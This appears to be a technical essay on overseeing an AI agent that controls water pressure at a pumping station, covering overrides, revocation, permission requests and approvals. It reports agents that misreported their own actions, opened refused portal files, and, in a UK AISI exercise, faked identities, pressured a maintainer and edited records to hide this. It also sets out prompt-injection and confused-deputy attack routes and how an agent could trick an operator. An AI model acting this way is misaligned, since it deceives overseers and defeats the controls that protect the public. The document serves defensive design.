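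The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System made its first save when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact, according to Air Force Magazine. It also saved a trainee who had lost consciousness under high acceleration, according to Edwards AFB, which tested the system. Both aircraft would probably have crashed if the pilot's stick position had always overridden the system.

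The laboratory that helped develop the system supplied the count of saves, which does not cover unnecessary pull-ups. Its claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is also harder to check than individual rescues. Still, an automatic pull-up is plainly the right response when the pilot is unconscious. A national commission on military aviation safety cited the system as a success and urged the services to give such protection greater priority, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

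The pilot keeps some authority under Auto GCAS and can override it, according to the trade site Defence Blog, which relays information from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. An unconscious pilot can't do that, and one who has misjudged the dive has no wish to. So the system overrules the pilot's current input but gives way to a deliberate override. This is a better version of the rule that "the human always wins", because an input that a person has left in place may no longer reflect a decision.

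The break-even argument helps explain why automation should override the pilot in the F-16 but yield to the pilots in the aircraft with MCAS. Pilots are usually reliable, but when an F-16 is a second from the ground, a command that continues the dive is almost certainly a mistake. The evidence for the automatic action then far outweighs the pilot's general record. MCAS was acting on a false reading, and the pilots' repeated resistance was a good sign that something was wrong. A collision-avoidance system with false terrain data could be dangerous for the same reason.

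Like Auto GCAS, the pumping station's interlock, which stops the pumps at 6.5 bar, responds to a measured condition that engineers chose in advance and can test. The aircraft record gives little support for letting an AI agent overrule Lee because the agent judges that Lee is making a mistake.

### Emergency override

An emergency override lets a person take control without waiting for the current holder to release it. In 2004, Martin and colleagues were still developing one, along with a way to notify anyone whose work it would affect. Without it, a user who couldn't wait had to work around the manager. That might deal with the emergency, but the manager would have no record of what the person was doing and could grant the same equipment to somebody else.

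The station's override should take effect immediately and stay in force until a person ends it. While it lasts, the gateway should refuse every command from the agent for the overridden equipment, including earlier commands that are still waiting. Lee should not have to keep repeating the 4.0 bar command the way the pilots had to keep correcting the stabiliser.

It should also leave Lee with working controls. The 737's cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, when they badly needed to move the stabiliser back. Shutting down the SCADA server to stop the agent would cause a similar problem, because Lee's screen uses the same server. Blocking the agent's credential at the gateway is better. The key-operated switch on the control panel can serve as a backup if the gateway has failed.

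An override determines who may command the equipment, but it doesn't have to expand what that person may do. Lee's ceiling stays at 6.0 bar, and the interlock still stops the pumps at 6.5 bar. If a trainee is alone on shift when a fire breaks out, the owner may want the override to come with extra permissions. These should be granted separately and have their own log entry, so that a colleague can review how the trainee used them.

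During a long override, Lee may forget about it and go home. It is safer to leave the override in force, send Lee a reminder after an hour and alert the next shift than to have the override expire. If it expired, the agent might resume while a repair crew was still working on the main. The station can run at a fixed setpoint for some time without the agent, though it uses some extra electricity.

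### Handing control back

Once the crew has fixed the leak, Lee can return control of the pressure to the agent. Lee should have to do this explicitly, because closing a window or logging out might only mean that Lee's shift is over. The gateway should confirm that no other operator has a hold on the pressure before it accepts the agent's next command.

The agent could then resume the plan it had before the leak and return to 4.2 bar, or treat Lee's 4.0 as the new baseline. The redesigned MCAS treats the pilot's last setting as the baseline. Suppose it moves the stabiliser 1.0 degree nose-down, the pilot trims 0.6 degrees back, and MCAS then adds another 0.5 degrees nose-down. When the angle of attack returns to normal, MCAS removes only that 0.5 degrees. The stabiliser returns to where the pilot had left it, 0.4 degrees nose-down from its original position.

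Joo and Kim's test software restored the original setpoint after every run. That is good practice in an experiment where nobody else has changed anything, but at the pumping station it could erase Lee's correction. The agent should keep the setpoint at 4.0 bar until it has read the current pressure, demand and repair status and made a new plan.

Undoing the preparations for a job can also interfere with other people. If two crews need the same valve shut and one finishes, reopening it could flood the other crew's trench. Martin and colleagues had preliminary algorithms to determine which preparations the software could reverse and which it should leave in place because another authorised job still required them. At the station, the valve should stay shut until the last crew releases its hold.

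Control may also pass from the agent to Lee, when the agent fails or reaches a decision it can't make. Lee then needs an accurate account of what the agent has done, and the agent may not supply one. In at least four of the 14 live runs at the Korean plant, agents reported setpoint changes that never happened. One reported five changes over more than three hours in which it had sent no commands. The handover summary on Lee's screen should therefore come from the gateway's log and the sensors.

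Lee may also need several minutes to understand the situation, especially if the agent has been handling the pressure for hours. The PLC should hold a safe setpoint during that time, and the agent should hand over early enough that Lee doesn't have to react within seconds. If the agent is following a rising demand forecast and has lost contact with one of its gauges, it should alert Lee while the pressure is still well within range.

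## What a compromised agent can still do

Lee may also have to take back control of the pressure because somebody has hijacked the agent. The owner then needs to know how far the agent could have moved the pressure before Lee noticed, and whether it could have got anyone else to send commands on its behalf.

### Four failures

People use "compromised" for several different failures, and the agent's limits don't contain all of them.

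| Failure | Example | Credential the gateway sees | Do the agent's limits hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | A planted line in a report steers the agent | Agent's | Yes |
| Stolen agent credential | An outsider copies the agent's key and sends commands as the agent | Agent's | Yes |
| Captured operator credential | The agent finds Lee's password and logs in as Lee | Operator's | No |
| Overreach with no attacker | The agent goes beyond its authority to finish its task | Agent's, if it uses the gateway at all | Only at the gateway |

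An issuer-based scope contains a hijacked agent because the gateway refuses the agent's command for 5.0 bar whether an attacker, a misread gauge or a good forecast prompted it.

The same limits apply to a thief who has the agent's credential, provided the gateway counts changes by issuer. If it counted them by connection, a thief who connected separately would get another allowance of 0.2 bar every 10 minutes. Counting by issuer also warns the owner, because the thief's changes use up the agent's allowance and the gateway starts refusing the real agent for acting too soon. If the agent has no scope of its own when nobody is logged in, the thief also needs an operator's token.

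An agent that uses Lee's credential gets Lee's limits. If it has only the password, it still can't set the pressure above 4.5 bar, because Lee has to touch a hardware key for those settings. But it could drop the pressure to 2.0 bar in one command, so the station should also require the touch for settings below 3.5 bar.

Overreach is harder to classify. If an agent requests 5.0 bar, the gateway refuses and the request does no harm. But the agent may then look for another way to reach its goal, such as the PLC's spare network port, where the gateway's rules don't apply.

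### How far the pressure can move

Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent when the setpoint is 4.0 bar and the agent hasn't changed it in the last 10 minutes. The highest setpoint it can reach t minutes later is:

P(t) = min(4.5, 4.0 + 0.2 × (1 + ⌊t/10⌋))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The agent reaches 4.2 bar at once, 4.4 after 10 minutes and 4.5 after 20, where it has to stop. Going down, it reaches 3.8, 3.6 and 3.5 bar at the same times.

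Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission or credential before it expires, stops the climb without reversing it. The last column uses the same rough costs as the earlier calculation of the agent's ceiling.

| Revocation after | Setpoint left by the hijacked agent | Setpoint left with an operator's credential | Rough cost with the agent's credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 bar | 6.0 bar | £2,000 |
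| 15 minutes | 4.4 bar | 6.0 bar | £26,500 |
| 25 minutes | 4.5 bar | 6.0 bar | £38,750 |

Noticing the hijacking 20 minutes sooner is therefore worth about £37,000, but only because the step limit makes the agent raise the pressure slowly. If the agent has an operator's password and no hardware key is required, it can set the pressure to 6.0 bar, the highest an operator may set, in one command. Revocation can then prevent further commands, but the mains are already at that pressure.

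### Harm inside the scope

The bound limits only how high or low the pressure can go, so an attacker can still do damage with commands that are individually harmless. Suppose the station runs a second pump whenever the setpoint is above 4.1 bar. A hijacked agent could switch the setpoint between 4.0 and 4.2 bar every 10 minutes, starting that pump three times an hour, or 72 times a day. Each start heats the motor and strains the parts around it, so a few weeks of these starts could wear out a pump that should have lasted years.

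An hourly limit of 0.6 bar on total movement would halve the number of starts. A limit on reversals works better. If the agent may change direction only four times a day, it can start the second pump at most three times. Four reversals are enough for ordinary morning and evening peaks, but an attacker could use them all before lunch, and Lee would then have to manage the evening peak.

A compromised agent can also do harm by choosing when to issue a permitted command. The agent is allowed to lower the pressure to 3.5 bar, and an attacker would have it do so just as people on the upper floors were coming home.

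Giving an agent permission to both read and write is another risk, as in Muruaga's example of the leaked documents. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes a demonstration in which researchers manipulated GitHub's agent workflows into posting information from private repositories in public comments. If the pumping agent can read the building's alarm codes and write to a public outage page, its pressure limits won't stop it from publishing the codes.

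All these limits assume that the agent can reach the PLC only through the gateway. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured what agents can do without that barrier. They connected four commercial PLCs to simulated industrial processes and gave agents built on five language models a harmful physical goal. Each agent had network access to a PLC but did not know which protocol the PLC used or which of its registers mattered.

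In 75 of 240 attempts (31.3%), the agent produced the harmful condition and sustained it long enough to count. Another 98 attempts ended before the agent read any valid data from the PLC. In 62 others, the agent changed a value that the process used but could not sustain the harm. An accepted command does not always cause physical damage, because the control logic may overwrite the value or the process may recover.

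Agents that had changed a relevant value went on to succeed 44.2% of the time with a limited view of the process and 64.0% with a fuller one. A hijacked pumping agent would have the fuller view, because its job involves reading the gauges. The tested agents received a malicious goal directly, so the results don't show how often injection would succeed. They do suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on an undocumented register map to protect an exposed PLC.

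### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. They usually report the share of attacks that make the agent follow the planted instructions. Some tests give the attacker one attempt, while others allow repeated attempts and count the attack as successful if any of them works.

Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic released in July. The card compares several companies' models on a test from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Gray Swan now also publishes its own results, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures from December. The table adds two sets of results that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's earlier system cards.

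| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no added safeguards | 31.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, July | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, July | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
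| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, July | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, July | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan, December | – | 2.3% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan, December | – | 94.3% within 15 |

The best models have become much better at resisting prompt injection in a year. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which succeeded Opus 5 in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

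However, the setting matters almost as much as the model. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was about 60 times higher in an unprotected browser than in a single attempt on Gray Swan's test. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it worked through a screen, the attack success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. An owner therefore can't apply a single rate from a system card to a pumping agent.

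Repeated attempts also aren't independent. If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, about 3.0% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 2.0%. For Opus 4.6 at a screen, independent attempts would make success practically certain by the 200th, but the reported figure is 78.6%. Some scenarios seem to resist attack however often the attacker tries, while others fail quickly. An owner could therefore test the agent on each kind of document it reads and keep the kinds where attacks succeed most often away from it.

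Even a low success rate is only limited reassurance at a station that runs every day. If a contractor's system planted one line a day and each had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 52%. The attempts aren't actually independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, unless the attacker learned from the failures.

The companies publishing these results have an interest in them. Anthropic published the July comparison, in which its models did best. In the same month, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) stated that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much more. OpenAI responded by training a model that searches for new attacks. The claim of saturation is hard to reconcile with the 20.0% on Gray Swan's test, unless OpenAI meant other tests.

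Gray Swan is more independent. According to iAfrica, the company says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps test items private so that developers can't train on them, and draws its attacks from public competitions. But Gray Swan does work with the companies it tests. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote a report on one large injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The tracker's change log lists a version 2.0 of the injection test, so the July and December figures may not be comparable.

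Resisting injection also differs from refusing a harmful request. Someone who has stolen Lee's login can give the agent an instruction directly, as Lee, without hiding it in a report. In tests without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Several agents exceeded their authority in 2026 without any attacker involved. In June, a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused a request from an OpenAI agent, which then opened non-public files on the portal anyway. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that this happened while OpenAI was training models to handle questions on government spending and health data in Australia.

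The portal held aggregated statistics, according to Australian officials, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent also visited three other government sites, where it used only public information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". The Australian government is investigating why its systems failed to detect the access.

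The agent's task was harmless, and it had no permissions on the portal for an owner to narrow. Limits set by OpenAI on which sites the agent could contact and what it could send them might have helped. The pumping station likewise needs a firewall on the agent's outgoing connections, because its gateway protects only the station's equipment.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a more detailed account of a similar failure. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

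In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

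AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents understood that the people were real. All the Mythos 5 actions came from 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, but that isn't an estimate of how often the model would act this way in ordinary use. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

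After OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found similar failures in its tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published in July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

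Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Gray Swan's tracker has since listed results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate iAfrica reports, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that often cheats on tasks is a poor candidate for wide permissions, although cheating isn't the same as exceeding a permission.

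*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) claims that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside the boundaries it has been given. If that holds outside Anthropic's tests, overreach will become rarer, but the owner would still need the gateway for the remaining cases.

### Getting another issuer to send the command

An agent that isn't allowed to set the pressure to 5.4 bar can sometimes get someone else to do it. This is the confused deputy problem again, but now the agent is the one using another's authority.

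A compromised agent might act through an ordinary service. Suppose a scheduler reads planned pressures from a shared calendar and may set any pressure up to 6.0 bar. If the agent can write to the calendar, it can enter 5.4 bar for six o'clock. The scheduler then sends the command under its own credential, and the gateway accepts it.

A compromised agent might also work through another agent. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. A hijacked pumping agent could leave a note asking a maintenance agent to open the drain valve, which the maintenance agent is allowed to do. If it complied, the station would lose water without either agent exceeding its permissions.

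The agent's remaining option is to trick a person into issuing the command. It might tell Lee that firefighters have opened hydrants and need 5.0 bar. If Lee believes it and touches the hardware key, the gateway receives a genuine command from an operator. AISI's agents tried to persuade people and their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

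Tracking where a request started makes the first two routes much harder to use. When the agent writes 5.4 bar to the calendar, trusted software attaches the agent's identity to the entry. The scheduler passes that identity on, and the gateway intersects the scopes of everyone in the chain:

[3.5, 4.5] ∩ [2.0, 6.0] = [3.5, 4.5]

The gateway refuses the request for 5.4 bar because it falls outside the result. The drain valve likewise stays shut because the pumping agent has no permission to open it. OAuth's nested record of actors could carry the chain, provided the owner made the gateway check every name in it.

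The intersection doesn't work for a person. Lee must be able to set 5.0 bar even when the agent suggested it, or the agent could block an operator's command by recommending it first. The system can only use the record of origin to warn Lee. The approval screen could show that the report of open hydrants came from the agent and that no flow meter confirms it. Lee can then phone the fire service.

Records of a command's origin also get lost. If Lee reads the agent's suggestion and types the number into another screen, the gateway attributes the command only to Lee. But software that recorded every influence would soon mark everything in the station as coming from the agent, because the agent's past settings affect the pressure readings that everyone uses. Recording explicit requests and the text they came from seems a workable compromise.

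### Revoking a credential

A compromised agent can keep acting until someone has noticed the problem and decided to revoke its permissions, and the decision has reached the gateway. In AISI's case, the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of an alert flagging the unusual traffic. If a hijacked agent at the pumping station went unnoticed for three days, it would have time to make 432 setpoint changes, unless an hourly or daily limit stopped it first.

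Even with short-lived tokens, a compromised agent can keep issuing commands after its access is revoked if the gateway checks only the token's signature and expiry time. Suppose a hijacked agent raises the pressure to 4.2 bar at 18:00, using a token that expires at 18:15, and Lee revokes its access at the token server at 18:05. The gateway will still accept a command at 18:10 that raises the pressure to 4.4 bar. It will refuse the next command at 18:20, because the token has expired and the server won't issue another.

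To hold the pressure at 4.2 bar, the gateway has to detect the revocation immediately. It can check every command with the server, which adds little overhead when the agent sends six an hour, or keep a list of revoked issuers that the server updates. If the gateway loses contact with the server, it should reject the agent's commands and let operators continue by a route that doesn't depend on the server.

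Short token lifetimes still help, because a stolen token soon expires even if nobody notices the theft. They don't help if the thief has the private key needed to obtain new tokens, or if a hijacked agent keeps renewing its own. The server can limit renewals by requiring a current token from Lee each time, so that the agent's access ends soon after Lee's shift does.

Revoking an operator's credential needs more preparation. If an agent has captured Lee's login, blocking that login also locks Lee out, possibly while the pressure is at 6.0 bar. Lee needs a second credential stored where the agent can't reach it, or the key-operated switch in the pump hall.

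Many organisations aren't ready to do any of this. The ITPro article describes trial agents that go into regular use with their original tokens still active, and recommends giving every agent a named owner, an expiry date for its access and a tested way to suspend it. Its author works for JumpCloud, which sells identity management software. In the company's survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US, programs and other non-human users outnumbered employees at 83% of organisations, but only 21% had controls to govern them.

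### Recovering afterwards

After blocking the agent, Lee should bring the pressure back to 4.0 bar in gradual steps. Someone should then check the pumps and valves, since the setpoint history can show an unusual number of starts but not how much wear they caused.

The agent may also have left behind things that still work without its credential, such as a calendar entry, a scheduled script, a token it passed to another agent, or an account it created. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. The gateway's log shows the agent's commands, but an investigator also needs the logs of every other system the agent could write to.

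The planted line is still in the maintenance report, too. If the owner gives the agent a new key and restarts it, the agent may read the same report and send the same commands. The owner has to remove the line from everything the agent reads, clear any notes the agent keeps between tasks, and check any other agents that read the report. If a credential was stolen instead, a new key is enough only if the owner knows how the thief got the old one.

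Anthropic and AISI both searched earlier runs for incidents they might have missed. The station could likewise search its logs for refused commands, frequent reversals and changes at odd hours. A clean record would be only mildly reassuring because, like Microsoft's count of blocked escalation attempts, it would leave out anything that went unnoticed.

The owner also depends on the agent's supplier for warnings. According to the Australian government, OpenAI knew about the access to the Medicare portal in August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox. A water company's contract could set a deadline for such reports and give the control room's phone number.

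When the agent returns, it can start with read-only access, and its proposed setpoints can be compared with what Lee does. If its proposals look right for a few weeks, the owner might restore a range of 3.9 to 4.1 bar, and later the full 3.5 to 4.5. The agent will be less useful in the meantime, and on busy evenings it will often have good reason to ask for more than its permissions allow.

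## When an agent asks for permission beyond its scope

Suppose the setpoint is 4.4 bar at six in the evening, and the pumping agent forecasts that people on the upper floors will soon lose water. The agent would raise the setpoint to 5.0 bar, but its ceiling is 4.5, so the gateway would refuse the command. The agent can instead send a request, a message that asks someone to allow the command and changes nothing until they do.

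An agent that can request permission may still try to act without it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes testing an office assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. The gateway therefore has to keep refusing the command until someone approves the request.

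### Five answers to the request

| Answer | Who issues the 5.0 bar command | Effect on later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nobody | The agent may repeat the request or try another way |
| Refuse with a reason | Nobody | The agent can plan within the limit |
| Grant one command | The agent, acting for Lee | The next one needs a new approval |
| Raise the ceiling for an hour | The agent, acting for Lee | It needs no approval up to 5.0 bar until the hour ends |
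| Have someone or something else send it | Lee, or a procedure that engineers approved beforehand | The agent's permissions stay the same |

A refusal without a reason doesn't show whether the problem was the pressure, the timing or the purpose, so the agent may request 4.9 bar and then 4.8. If the refusal includes the limit, the agent can at least raise the pressure by the 0.1 bar it is allowed.

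Lee may also want to refuse a range of pressures rather than a single value. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI assistants. They recommend that tools distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. Lee could then refuse 5.0 bar now, or refuse anything above 4.5 bar for the evening. If Lee chose the evening limit, the gateway would reject further requests above 4.5 bar without showing them to Lee. It should still log them, as it does refused commands, because a run of requests might also point to a real emergency.

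If Lee lifts the ceiling but not the step limit, the agent has to raise the pressure to 4.6, 4.8 and then 5.0 bar, which takes 20 minutes. A grant that expired after 15 minutes would leave the pressure at 4.8 bar. The grant should therefore specify the exact change, waive the step limit for it and specify how the pressure comes down again.

The grant should also state the new setpoint, not the size of the increase. If the agent sends "raise by 0.6 bar", gets no reply and sends it again, the pressure could rise twice, to 5.6 bar. Biometric Update's article describes a more general remedy, in which the system recognises an identical retry and returns the original reference number instead of creating a second request. After approval, a separate service reads the details from the stored record, not from the agent, and checks that the approver still has authority.

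Raising the ceiling for an hour saves Lee from approving every adjustment, but it also lets the agent send six commands that nobody reviews individually. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong command would be about 6%. Anyone who hijacked the agent during that hour could use the higher ceiling too.

If Lee sends the command, Lee is the issuer and the agent's scope doesn't change, although Lee might copy the agent's number without much thought. Engineers could instead write a procedure that works even when Lee is away. When two flow meters show that hydrants are open, it would set the pressure to 5.0 bar for at most an hour, then lower it in steps. The agent could request the procedure, but it would run only if both meters showed open hydrants. This is probably the best of the five answers for foreseeable emergencies.

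Gekker and colleagues suggest researching another option, in which an agent acts tentatively before approval and the system reverses the action if the reviewer says no. This could work for 4.6 bar, where mistakes are fairly minor, but not for an action that could burst a main, because that damage can't be reversed.

### Why an agent may not approve its own request

Let S be the agent's scope, R the commands it may request and A the commands it may approve without anyone else. Its real scope is then:

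S ∪ (R ∩ A)

If R and A both include 5.0 bar, the agent can set 5.0 bar at any time, and the 4.5 bar ceiling only adds a step.

Self-approval is also poor evidence that a command is right. Whatever misled the agent when it wrote the request, such as a planted line of text or a faulty gauge, will probably mislead it again when it reviews the request. If 1% of an agent's requests are wrong and it approves them all, 1% of the approved commands will be wrong.

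An agent that takes a second look at its own request can catch some mistakes, and an owner should encourage this. The second look doesn't need to count as an approval, because its benefit will appear as a lower error rate in the agent's requests. If the measured rate falls far enough, the owner can raise the agent's ceiling.

The rule must also cover indirect self-approval. An agent could click the approve button on Lee's screen, edit the list of approvers or start a copy of itself to approve the request. A hardware key that Lee has to touch prevents the first, and the agent must have no write access to the approval system. Microsoft bars agents from even starting an approval for the riskiest changes, which is stricter than this rule requires.

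### Approval by a second agent

Organisations often require two people to agree before anyone takes a risky action. Gekker and colleagues argue that this works because the reviewers bring different context and make relatively uncorrelated errors. Two AI agents, however, share blind spots and may both fall for the same malicious text.

If half the pumping agent's wrong requests come from a blind spot it shares with the second agent, and the second agent catches nine in ten of the others, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.55%. That is still slightly above the break-even rate, so the station would lose money by accepting these requests.

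The owner can make the two agents less likely to make the same mistakes by using models from different suppliers and giving them different information. The reviewer might see the proposed setpoint and the sensor readings but not the maintenance report or the first agent's explanation, so text planted in the report could not reach it directly. Gekker and colleagues still advise against making review by agents a primary safeguard, and prefer human review, hardware-enforced limits or formal verification.

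A second agent is safer if it can reject requests but cannot approve them. If it is hijacked, it can block useful requests but cannot raise anyone's permission limit. The log should include its rejections so that Lee can see whether it is blocking requests that merited review.

### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, proposes a system for controlling what company agents may read and do. It has three tiers of approval, plus a group of actions that agents cannot request at all. The station could use all four, with pressure limits chosen here for illustration:

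| Tier | How the agent gets approval | Mouzouni's example | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | It needs none | Drafting a document | 3.5 to 4.5 bar |
| Soft approval | The user confirms in the agent's own interface | Sending an internal message | Above 4.5 and up to 4.7 bar |
| Strong approval | The user confirms outside the agent's environment, with a second login factor or a biometric check | Signing a contract | Above 4.7 and up to 5.0 bar |
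| Excluded | It cannot ask | Dismissing an employee | Moving the interlock's trip point |

Mouzouni adds a rule about how the agent's permissions relate to the user's. If P_user is the set of operations the user may perform and P_agent the set the agent may perform for that user, then:

P_agent ⊂ P_user

For every operation o that both may perform, the agent must also need at least as strict an approval tier T as the user:

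T(o, agent) ≥ T(o, user)

Like the intersection of scopes, the subset rule keeps the agent within its user's permissions, so no permission can belong only to agents. The subset is also strict, so the user may do at least one thing that the agent may not. The agent's permissions can still be broad, since an agent that could do everything Lee can except move the trip point would satisfy the rule.

Strong approval requires a channel outside the agent's environment that the agent cannot read or write to, and an approver who uses a separate authentication factor. Mouzouni checked the published documentation of Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI against these conditions. All four platforms could ask a person for approval, but each did so through a channel connected to the agent's session or conversation. Copilot Studio came closest to an external channel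 because it sends the request by email, but the answer returns to the agent's workflow as text that the agent can read.

This survey has one author, who is affiliated with a company in the field, and the platforms may have changed since early 2026. It also doesn't show that an agent on any of them could forge an approval, because an agent that can read an answer can't necessarily write one. An owner would need to test that directly.

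The evidence for the design is also limited. In a prototype with invented company data, the three tiers blocked all five attacks that Mouzouni tried, while ordinary role-based permissions blocked four. The remaining attack was an agent emailing confidential prices, which the tiers were designed to stop. Mouzouni had written a formal model of the permission rules but had not yet run the program that would check it. A separate model passed an automated check of 4.6 million states, but it covers out-of-date content and failures of the permission service, not the subset rule.

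Michael and Roesner found that a setting's name doesn't always show who approves an action. In their tests from late May to early June 2026, Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even when they had set it to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft and marked the tool call as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An email draft is minor, but a pumping agent shouldn't be able to infer permission for 5.0 bar from Lee's request to "keep everyone supplied".

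Michael and Roesner found other problems with control in the five agents. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave them no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions still had that access when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for the remote browser it operated. These products change quickly, and the researchers could see only the agents' outward behaviour, so an owner should repeat such tests after each update.

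### Software that answers for the user

Lee could avoid some requests by setting rules in advance or letting software predict the answers. Michael and Roesner sorted 21 proposed permission systems by how the user states a policy, how the system turns that into an internal policy, and how it enforces the result:

| Stage | Options, from least to most user control |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | No user input, plain language, security labels, fixed choices, structured rules, any program the user writes |
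| Deriving the internal policy | No user input, an AI prediction, an AI translation of the user's words, a fixed translation, the user's exact rules |
| Enforcing it | No known mechanism, an outside party's mechanism, an AI reviewer, AI-written checks for each task, AI-written checks from the policy, ordinary software, the user's decision each time |

The station's pressure limits are structured rules that ordinary software applies exactly as the owner wrote them. Of the 21 proposals, 12 tried to reduce the user's effort, 11 had some formal basis for their policies, and 12 used enforcement that produces the same result every time. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. A station would need to do this whenever an agent's error rate changed.

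In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict people's permission decisions. They asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant that booked travel, handled bank accounts and did other everyday tasks. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing personal data with the assistant's tools. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

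Participants shared too much far more often than too little, and 97% shared unnecessary data at least once. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was needed, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

The researchers then built a predictor by combining a language model with a method that compares each user with others who made similar choices. It matched users' lasting decisions to share or withhold data 85.1% of the time. When it answered only the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%.

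The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always predicted sharing would have been right for 69.3% of the decisions in the test data. The predictor did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%, when it had no history for a user, and reached 77.7% with a history of one to four queries.

A more serious limit is that Wu and colleagues measured agreement with users, not whether the users were right. A predictor that perfectly copied someone who shares too much would also share too much. If the station trained a predictor on Lee's approvals, it would learn Lee's habits on tired evenings as well as Lee's good judgement. The study also concerned data sharing, so its accuracy figures are little evidence of how well a predictor would handle pump commands.

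### How often people catch a bad request

The break-even calculation gives a rough idea of how good an approver needs to be. With the same £500 gain, £100,000 loss and 1% error rate as before, suppose Lee approves every correct request for 5.0 bar and catches a share c of the wrong ones. The average value of each request, in pounds, is then:

500 × 0.99 − 100,000 × 0.01 × (1 − c)

This is positive only when c is above about 50%. If Lee catches fewer than about half of the wrong requests, the station would do better to refuse every request.

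Researchers have measured catch rates in other settings, with very different results:

| Test | Who decided | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated day of everyday tasks | People asked about every action | 59.6% |
| Same day | People asked only about actions that a model had flagged | 53.9% |
| Same day | People using rules they had set beforehand | 39.6% |
| Dangerous coding commands | Human testers | 13.6% |
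| Same coding commands | Anthropic's automatic reviewer | 89% |

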